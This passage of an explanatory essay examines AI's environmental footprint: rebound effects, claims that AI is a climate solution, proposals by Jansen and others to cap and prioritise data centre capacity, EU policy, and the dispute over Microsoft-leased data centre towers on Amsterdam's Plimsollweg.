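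The AI researchers Sasha Luccioni and Emma Strubell and the scholar Kate Crawford examined this problem in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025). *Expert Assessment* draws on their work to attribute rebound to market pressures on AI companies, which reinvest their savings in expansion. It separates direct rebound, where people use a cheaper system more, from indirect rebound, where they spend the time or money saved on something else that uses resources. It adds that companies often highlight marginal efficiency gains and overlook rebound, which hides the net harm from rising total consumption. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, are more cautious, writing that growth "may" fully cancel the gains. There is therefore a strong case that efficiency is insufficient, but it remains unproven that efficiency makes AI's footprint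 larger than it would otherwise have been.

Vanderbauwhede argues that making computing devices causes more emissions than running them, so frequent replacement can cancel the benefit of more efficient models. His figures support this for phones, where manufacturing, distribution and disposal account for 72 percent of the climate impact, but not for servers, where manufacturing accounts for only about 20 percent.

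Like network engineers, many computing researchers overlook rebound. *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (2026) reviews a research community founded to study computing within limits. About 60 percent of the community's papers mention efficiency, but only about 20 percent also discuss rebound or Jevons' paradox.

### AI as a climate solution

Jansen and Thorne's AI Now Institute chapter, *Predatory Delay*, addresses the argument by AI's defenders that the technology will save more energy elsewhere than it uses. The title is the writer Alex Steffen's term for postponing climate action. Jansen and Thorne reject three "myths": that AI is immaterial, that it will speed up the transition away from fossil fuels, and that it is a climate solution. They counter the first by pointing to the electricity, water and hardware that AI uses.

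In discussing the energy transition, Jansen and Thorne look at who is buying AI. The research firm Gartner expected oil and gas companies to increase their spending on AI software from $1.5 billion in 2024 to $2.9 billion in 2027. (The chapter's main text gives the 2027 figure as $2.7 billion, but its footnote gives $2.9 billion.) They also cite the journalist Karen Hao, who reported that Microsoft had earned hundreds of millions of dollars by selling AI to companies including ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell. The oil companies used it to speed up exploration and extraction, and the resulting emissions were several times what Microsoft's carbon removal could offset.

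Spending on software doesn't show how much extra oil was extracted, but Kunkel and colleagues come closer to explaining how AI could increase production. They cite an industry analysis suggesting that AI and digitalisation can cut oil and gas production costs by 10 to 20 percent, and lower costs can increase demand and slow the move to cleaner energy. This is the rebound effect again, in an industry where more output means more emissions. But much of this technology, such as software for simulating oil reservoirs, isn't generative AI, so the evidence is more relevant to the tech industry's oil and gas customers than to chatbots.

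Jansen and Thorne also describe "air-booking", in which data centres reserve far more capacity on the electricity grid than they use or need. Suppose an operator reserves 100 megawatts and draws 40. If the grid company has to keep the other 60 available, it can't promise them to a housing estate or a factory, and the grid looks full even though some of its capacity is unused. The operator may have good reasons for reserving the extra capacity, such as plans to expand. More efficient servers would not release it, but new rules on grid connections could. The chapter gives no figure for how much capacity is tied up by air-booking.

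The best evidence against Jansen and Thorne's third point comes from the IEA. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the agency estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions by the equivalent of about 5 percent of energy-related emissions in 2035, several times what it expects data centres to emit. The savings would come from, for example, more efficient factories, buildings and transport. Toerless Eckert, a network engineer on the workshop's programme committee, similarly argued in a comment on the RIPE Labs article that online services can replace travel and paper, and that any growth of the internet that brings a net benefit to the planet is good. He added that people with little or no connectivity need more internet, which is a serious objection to any general call to shrink it.

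Jansen and Thorne's chapter predates the IEA's estimate, but its criticism of such promises still applies. They write that AI has a poor record of delivering environmental benefits, and borrow the phrase "chronic potentialitis" from the researcher Vlad Coroama for the industry's habit of announcing savings that don't follow. In farming, for example, they write that AI can help spread pesticides more precisely but may also postpone deeper reform. The IEA itself said that nothing yet ensured the wide adoption its estimate assumes.

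Their reply gives a stronger reason not to count savings in advance than to conclude that the savings won't come. The chapter doesn't survey AI projects and their results, and the effect may vary widely. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) points to differences between industries, which a single worldwide figure would hide. Savings are also hard to prove because someone has to estimate what would have happened without AI. The same is true of the oil that AI supposedly helped to extract.

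### Measurement as a remedy

At the IAB workshop, speakers on metrics started from the maxim that you cannot improve what you don't measure. Manojlovic advised focusing on "actions - not on measurements". Jansen objects to what she calls "sustainability through data collection", the belief that good enough data will resolve conflicts over resources. In her slides, she quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who describes "a persistent attempt to collapse the political into the technical". Residents and a data centre operator may agree on how much water a site will use and still disagree about whether it should have the water.

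Sameer Shah makes a similar argument in *Improving “water efficiency” of data centres is a red herring* (Water Alternatives, 2026). He values research that measures water use, but warns that on its own it can make overuse look like a problem that better cooling technology can solve. In June 2026, Microsoft's chief executive compared the water a modern data centre uses in a year with that of a single restaurant. Even if that comparison were right for the site itself, it would leave out the water used in the supply chain. Shah suspects that gains in water efficiency could be used to justify building faster, while many opponents object to data centres for reasons that have little to do with water.

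Jansen nevertheless wants much more disclosure, and she and Thorne also call for whistleblower protection. The two positions are compatible if the data inform a decision that people are still free to make, including a decision not to build. Measurement helps the public judge a proposal and check what happens afterwards. It is also necessary for enforcing the limits Jansen demands, since nobody can enforce a cap on water or electricity without knowing how much a site uses. She objects to reporting that leads to no decision. She and Thorne point out that the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres to report their water use but not to reduce it.

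## Interviews, workshops and the case for limiting data centres

If efficiency and reporting aren't enough, someone has to decide how much computing to allow and who gets it. Jansen and Niels ten Oever held more than 20 interviews and three workshops to find out what people would choose if they had to make that decision. Their chapter *More Compute for a Burning Planet?*, in a 2026 book that Jansen co-edited, is based on this research.

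### From a Brussels workshop to a scarcity approach

In *Down with Data Centres*, Jansen and Cath (2024) reported on a session they held that January at Privacy Camp, a digital rights conference in Brussels. They argued that European policy assumes an endless supply of water, fuel and land, and that regulation should instead start from the premise that these are scarce. Jansen's example was the metaverse, the virtual world Meta was then promoting. Under present policy, a municipality asks how to supply such a project with land, water and renewable power, whereas a scarcity approach would require it to ask first whether those resources should go to households or to computing in the public interest.

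Jansen also told the session that responsibility for data centres is split between local, national and European authorities, so companies can play one off against another. Participants added that governments subsidise data centres and depend on cloud companies for their own work, which makes them less able, and perhaps less willing, to regulate. This is a problem for Jansen's later research, whose participants wanted to put governments in charge.

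That research used defamiliarisation, a method from literary theory that makes familiar things look strange so that people notice what they take for granted. In this case, that was the assumption that computing will keep growing and the market will deal with the damage. Jansen and ten Oever asked experts to design AI infrastructure for a world short of resources, then compared their proposals with existing policy. In her article on regenerative infrastructure, Jansen describes the task as writing a policy focused on limits, reduction and redistribution.

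The participants wanted to rank AI uses by public interest and give the most useful ones priority for present and future capacity. They would refuse some kinds of storage and computing. Large projects would need an end-of-life plan, and industrial policy would favour companies that contribute to the ecosystem and the technical community. They expected the state to enforce these measures.

The last result follows partly from the exercise, because people who have to ration something will look for someone to do it, and the state is the obvious candidate. The workshops are useful evidence of what informed people ask for once they stop assuming growth, which is what Jansen wanted to learn. But the participants weren't a sample of the public, and a workshop can't show whether a policy would save any water or electricity, or what people would lose if the state refused their computing.

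Jansen's participants imagined a competent, democratic state that puts wellbeing above profit. Her keynote slides describe "a certain nostalgia" in this vision for the Western European welfare state. She welcomes the attention to social justice, but notes that participants said more about redistribution and access than about dismantling colonial and extractive structures. A welfare state could share computing fairly among its own citizens and still import the minerals from mines that poison water in other countries.

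### Who decides which computing is unnecessary?

Jansen's slides include the heading "Limiting unnecessary AI", which is the hardest part of the proposal to put into practice. A single data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and an image generator, and the same chips can switch between these jobs within seconds, so no official could judge every task.

The state could instead set priorities when it allocates scarce resources such as building permits, grid connections or water supplies. This ranking would be much cruder, but part of the industry would accept something like it. The Dutch Data Center Association wants permit decisions to take more account of the type of data centre and its customers, according to *Bouw Amsterdams Microsoft-datacenter verstoord* (Monterie, 2026).

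AI's achievements in research make its uses harder to rank. AI models have now solved famous open problems in mathematics and are contributing to biology and drug development. Jansen's participants would presumably rank such work highly. But it comes largely from general-purpose models that also write advertising copy, and companies train these models mainly for paying customers. A state that refused the trivial uses would cut some of the income that pays for the valuable ones. It would also have to guess which systems will matter. A committee ranking AI uses in 2023 could easily have put chatbots near the bottom.

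This is a good argument against banning general-purpose AI, but a weaker one against limiting data centres. A government can value a mathematical proof and still refuse a site that would take grid capacity from a new housing estate. It could also reserve computing for research, though few states could afford to train the most capable models themselves.

### Mud batteries and reusable servers

Jansen's longer-term idea is regenerative computing, infrastructure that helps restore the places it draws resources from. She borrows the idea from the architect Bill Reed, who distinguished "doing things better" from "doing better things".

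Jansen's more practical proposals are for fewer machines that last longer, and for servers that can be reused and fully recycled. She cites research by Plantin and Marquet on the Open Compute Project, through which Facebook pushed for wider and heavier servers, so that data centres had to alter their floors. If companies can redesign hardware to fit in more computing, she argues, they can redesign it for reuse. They have much less commercial reason to do so, so she wants environmental requirements and state subsidies for research.

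The more speculative part would replace silicon with non-polluting or even compostable materials. Her lab has experimented with mud batteries made with the artist Sunjoo Lee. Bacteria called geobacter break down organic matter in the mud and release electrons, which a circuit can collect as a current. Ten Oever told the University of Amsterdam that making their own electricity led them to ask how to manage with what the bacteria supplied, instead of how much energy a product needed.

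A jar like this typically produces milliwatts at best, while a modern AI chip draws around a kilowatt, so running one chip would take about a million jars. Such experiments are meant to make people question why computers take the form they do. Jansen doesn't present the batteries as a substitute for the power grid, and her slides describe such experiments as "not about functional prototypes".

### The demands in *Within Bounds*

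The policy demands Jansen's organisations have signed are more conventional. Five groups wrote *Within Bounds* for the AI Action Summit, which governments and companies attended in Paris in February 2025. They were the Green Screen Coalition, the Green Web Foundation, Beyond Fossil Fuels, Aspiration and Jansen's critical infrastructure lab. More than 100 organisations signed. The Green Screen Coalition and its co-authors grouped their 15 demands under five headings:

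- Phase out fossil fuels
- Computing within limits
- Responsible supply chains
- Equitable participation
- Transparency

The second heading is closest to the scarcity approach. Under it, the Green Screen Coalition and the other signatories ask governments for "moratoria or caps" on the energy demand of data centres, meaning either a temporary halt to new building or a maximum that it must stay within. They say that where energy is scarce, schools, hospitals, households, and electric heating and transport should take priority over AI. They also say that new data centres must not deplete the water and land that people need.

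A cap would deal with the rebound effect directly, because cheaper computing could raise demand but not push total energy use past the limit. It would probably also make the remaining capacity more expensive, so it needs the priority list. Without the list, the richest buyers would get most of that capacity, which Jansen already objects to. The signatories don't say how high the cap should be or how a government should calculate it.

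They also ask for data centres to run on new renewable power, so that the centres don't take existing wind power from other users, as residents feared in the Dutch dispute of 2022. They want technology companies to stop selling AI to the oil and gas industry and to cut emissions and harm in their supply chains. They want affected communities, including those near mines and factories, to have a say well before a project starts.

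### What European law requires and what Brussels plans

The EU's AI Act does little of this. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and share that documentation with the European Commission's AI Office on request. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. The Act also provides for technical standards on energy efficiency and encourages voluntary codes on environmental impact. It partly meets the demand for measurement, but the public doesn't get the figures, and the documentation duty doesn't cover water or hardware. The Act doesn't cap energy use or give hospitals priority over chatbots. The Energy Efficiency Directive adds reporting requirements for data centres but doesn't cap their energy use either.

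The Commission is also planning minimum performance standards for new and existing data centres, and an assessment of whether they are needed is due by 2027, according to The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres amid concerns over soaring* (2026). Such standards could remove the most wasteful sites but would not limit the total.

The Commission wants that total to grow. On 3 June 2026 it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act to address Europe's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026). The aim is to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The industry usually measures capacity in megawatts, so tripling it would triple the power the buildings can draw, however efficient their chips are.

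The proposed Act would speed up permits for new sites, according to the AI Policy Bulletin (2026). Faster permits are likely to leave residents less time to object. In the Bulletin, Salvatore d'Ambrosio argues that Parliament and the member states should amend the Act to give towns a voice, a share of the benefits and enforceable commitments. Those changes would bring it closer to the demand for participation.

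Beyond Fossil Fuels complains in *Big tech/big threat* (2026) that no comprehensive impact assessment has examined the expansion's economic consequences or who would pay for them. The Commission did publish an impact assessment with its proposal, so the dispute is over what it covers. A separate agreement with the industry may not add much protection, because it would be voluntary and impose no new green commitments, according to a leaked draft reported in Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026).

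### Three towers in Amsterdam

These demands are being tested in a dispute in Amsterdam, where the British company Pure DC is building three data centre towers on the Plimsollweg, in the city's western port area. The campus will cost €1 billion, and Microsoft has rented all of it, according to *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

The city received the building permit application in December 2019 and approved it in November 2020. The province granted the environmental permits in July 2025. That December, the legal foundation PILP wrote to the province on behalf of Jansen's lab and its four partners. They objected that the towers would take so much grid capacity that homes and other businesses could not connect. They also argued that a well-functioning democracy should be able to reconsider decisions made years earlier.

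Two members of parliament from the Party for the Animals then asked the government to respond. Housing minister Boekholt-O'Sullivan answered on 2 April 2026, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen* (2026). She agreed that the project would leave less space and energy for homes, care and schools. But the developer had contracted its grid capacity before the shortage and did not have to give it up. She knew of no way to withdraw the permit unless new legislation applied, and said the choice had belonged to the city and the province.

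The minister also said that nobody had explicitly decided to put the data centre ahead of housing. The grid operator and its customer had made a contract, as the law allowed, without any government decision. This strongly supports Jansen's argument that such choices are political even when no politician makes them.

Dividing Pure DC's project into three towers did not affect whether the national ban on hyperscale data centres applied, although critics say the company avoided the ban that way. The ban covers only sites with more than 10 hectares of built floor area and a grid connection of at least 70 megawatts. The towers have a 99-megawatt connection but only 2.2 hectares in total, so they would be exempt even as a single building, and even if Pure DC applied today. They have 45 megawatts per hectare, compared with 7 for a site exactly at both thresholds. As chips pack more computing into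 less space, a ban that depends on floor area will miss more and more of the sites that strain the grid.

Jansen said the towers could use as much electricity as all of Amsterdam's households. The minister calculated that they would use about 0.87 terawatt-hours a year if they ran at full load throughout. That is about 1,700 kilowatt-hours for each of the city's roughly half a million households, close to what a small flat uses. Her comparison is therefore reasonable as an upper limit, though data centres rarely use the full capacity of their connection all year. Gore-Langton cites the newspaper *NRC* for the stronger claim that the site will use as much electricity as the whole of Amsterdam. This is much less plausible, because the city's total also includes its offices, shops, trams and existing data centres. He gives the campus's size as 78 megawatts, which may refer to the computing equipment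 alone.

The Netherlands already has a version of the priority rule described in *Within Bounds*. Since April 2024, regulators have ranked requests for scarce grid capacity by social importance. Housing gets priority, but a commercial data centre gets it only if a vital service such as a hospital needs the centre. So a state can rank users without inspecting every computing task. But the rule came too late for the Plimsollweg, and reopening old contracts could require compensation.

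Ranking the uses of AI would be harder, because data centre customers have no duty to tell the Dutch authorities what they use the capacity for. When the members of parliament asked what Microsoft would do with the servers, the minister didn't know.

An appeal against the environmental permits was still pending in April, but construction went ahead. The action group Geef Tegengas occupied the site in June and again on 6 November, when activists sprayed slogans on the concrete foundations and nobody worked there, according to Dagblad010's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026). Many of the protesters also objected to Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, so the occupations reflect more than concern about electricity. The government has promised to study whether future cases need further rules, but the minister said she saw no other lessons to draw.

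### If only one place sets limits

Limiting data centres in one place may send them elsewhere. Participants in the 2024 workshop warned that opposition in privileged communities moves data centres to places where people have less influence. European data centres planned for 2026 to 2028 are on average 175 kilometres from a major city, compared with 46 kilometres for those delivered between 2022 and 2025, according to Reuters data cited in a Social Europe commentary. The figures show that developers can move when one location becomes difficult, but not that protest drove them out, since they are looking for cheaper land and electricity and faster grid connections.

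Moving a data centre isn't always bad, since a site with spare wind power and plenty of water may do less harm than one in Amsterdam. But it weakens any argument that local bans reduce the total. American opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to the AI Policy Bulletin. In November, voters in about 50 places decided whether to allow data centres, and all but one chose to block them, according to The Firewall's *Datahonger van Big Tech leidt ook in Nederland tot meer datacenters* (2026). In *The earthly limits of data centre resistance*, Tsui and Martin (2026) argue that the prospect of data centres in space exposes the limits of resistance based only on nearby harm. An EU-wide cap would at least stop member states from competing for the same projects, though companies could still build outside the EU.

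Supporters of expansion reply that Europe would then fall further behind the United States and China. Ten Oever answers that the prize for winning that race is "a ruined planet". This doesn't address the better argument for building, which is that American companies dominate the cloud and could use Europe's dependence against it. The Social Europe commentary accepts that argument but proposes conditions. Developers would help pay for the grid, researchers and small firms would get access to publicly funded computing, and governments would decide which uses come first when power or water is short.

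Building data centres in Europe doesn't by itself reduce that dependence. An American company, for example, will use all of the Plimsollweg towers. The minister herself wrote that customers' choice of suppliers is the main factor in dependence. Expansion would help if European companies ran the new capacity or public bodies reserved some of it. A strict cap could also make that harder, unless European and public-interest computing had priority.

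Even regional limits tend to have exceptions. In July 2026, Switch Datacenters took a first step towards building in an area near Amsterdam where new data centres are supposed to be banned. It signed an agreement with the municipality of Uithoorn, dozens of greenhouse growers and the grid company Liander (Van der Beek, 2026, *Switch Datacenters omzeilt bouwstop via vergroeningsplan*). On 2 December, the province of Noord-Holland granted an exemption for a data centre in nearby Aalsmeer, which still needs a permit (Provincie Noord-Holland, 2026, *Provincie verleent ontheffing voor datacenter in Aalsmeer*).

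Companies have found the limits of the power grid harder to avoid. The American company Equinix plans a large data centre in south-east Amsterdam that would use 1.1 billion litres of drinking water a year when complete in 2036. By August, more than 400 people and groups had formally responded to the draft environmental permit. Equinix will build only a quarter of the data centre for now, because the grid can't yet supply the rest, according to NL Times' *Construction permit granted for massive data center in Amsterdam Zuidoost* (2026).
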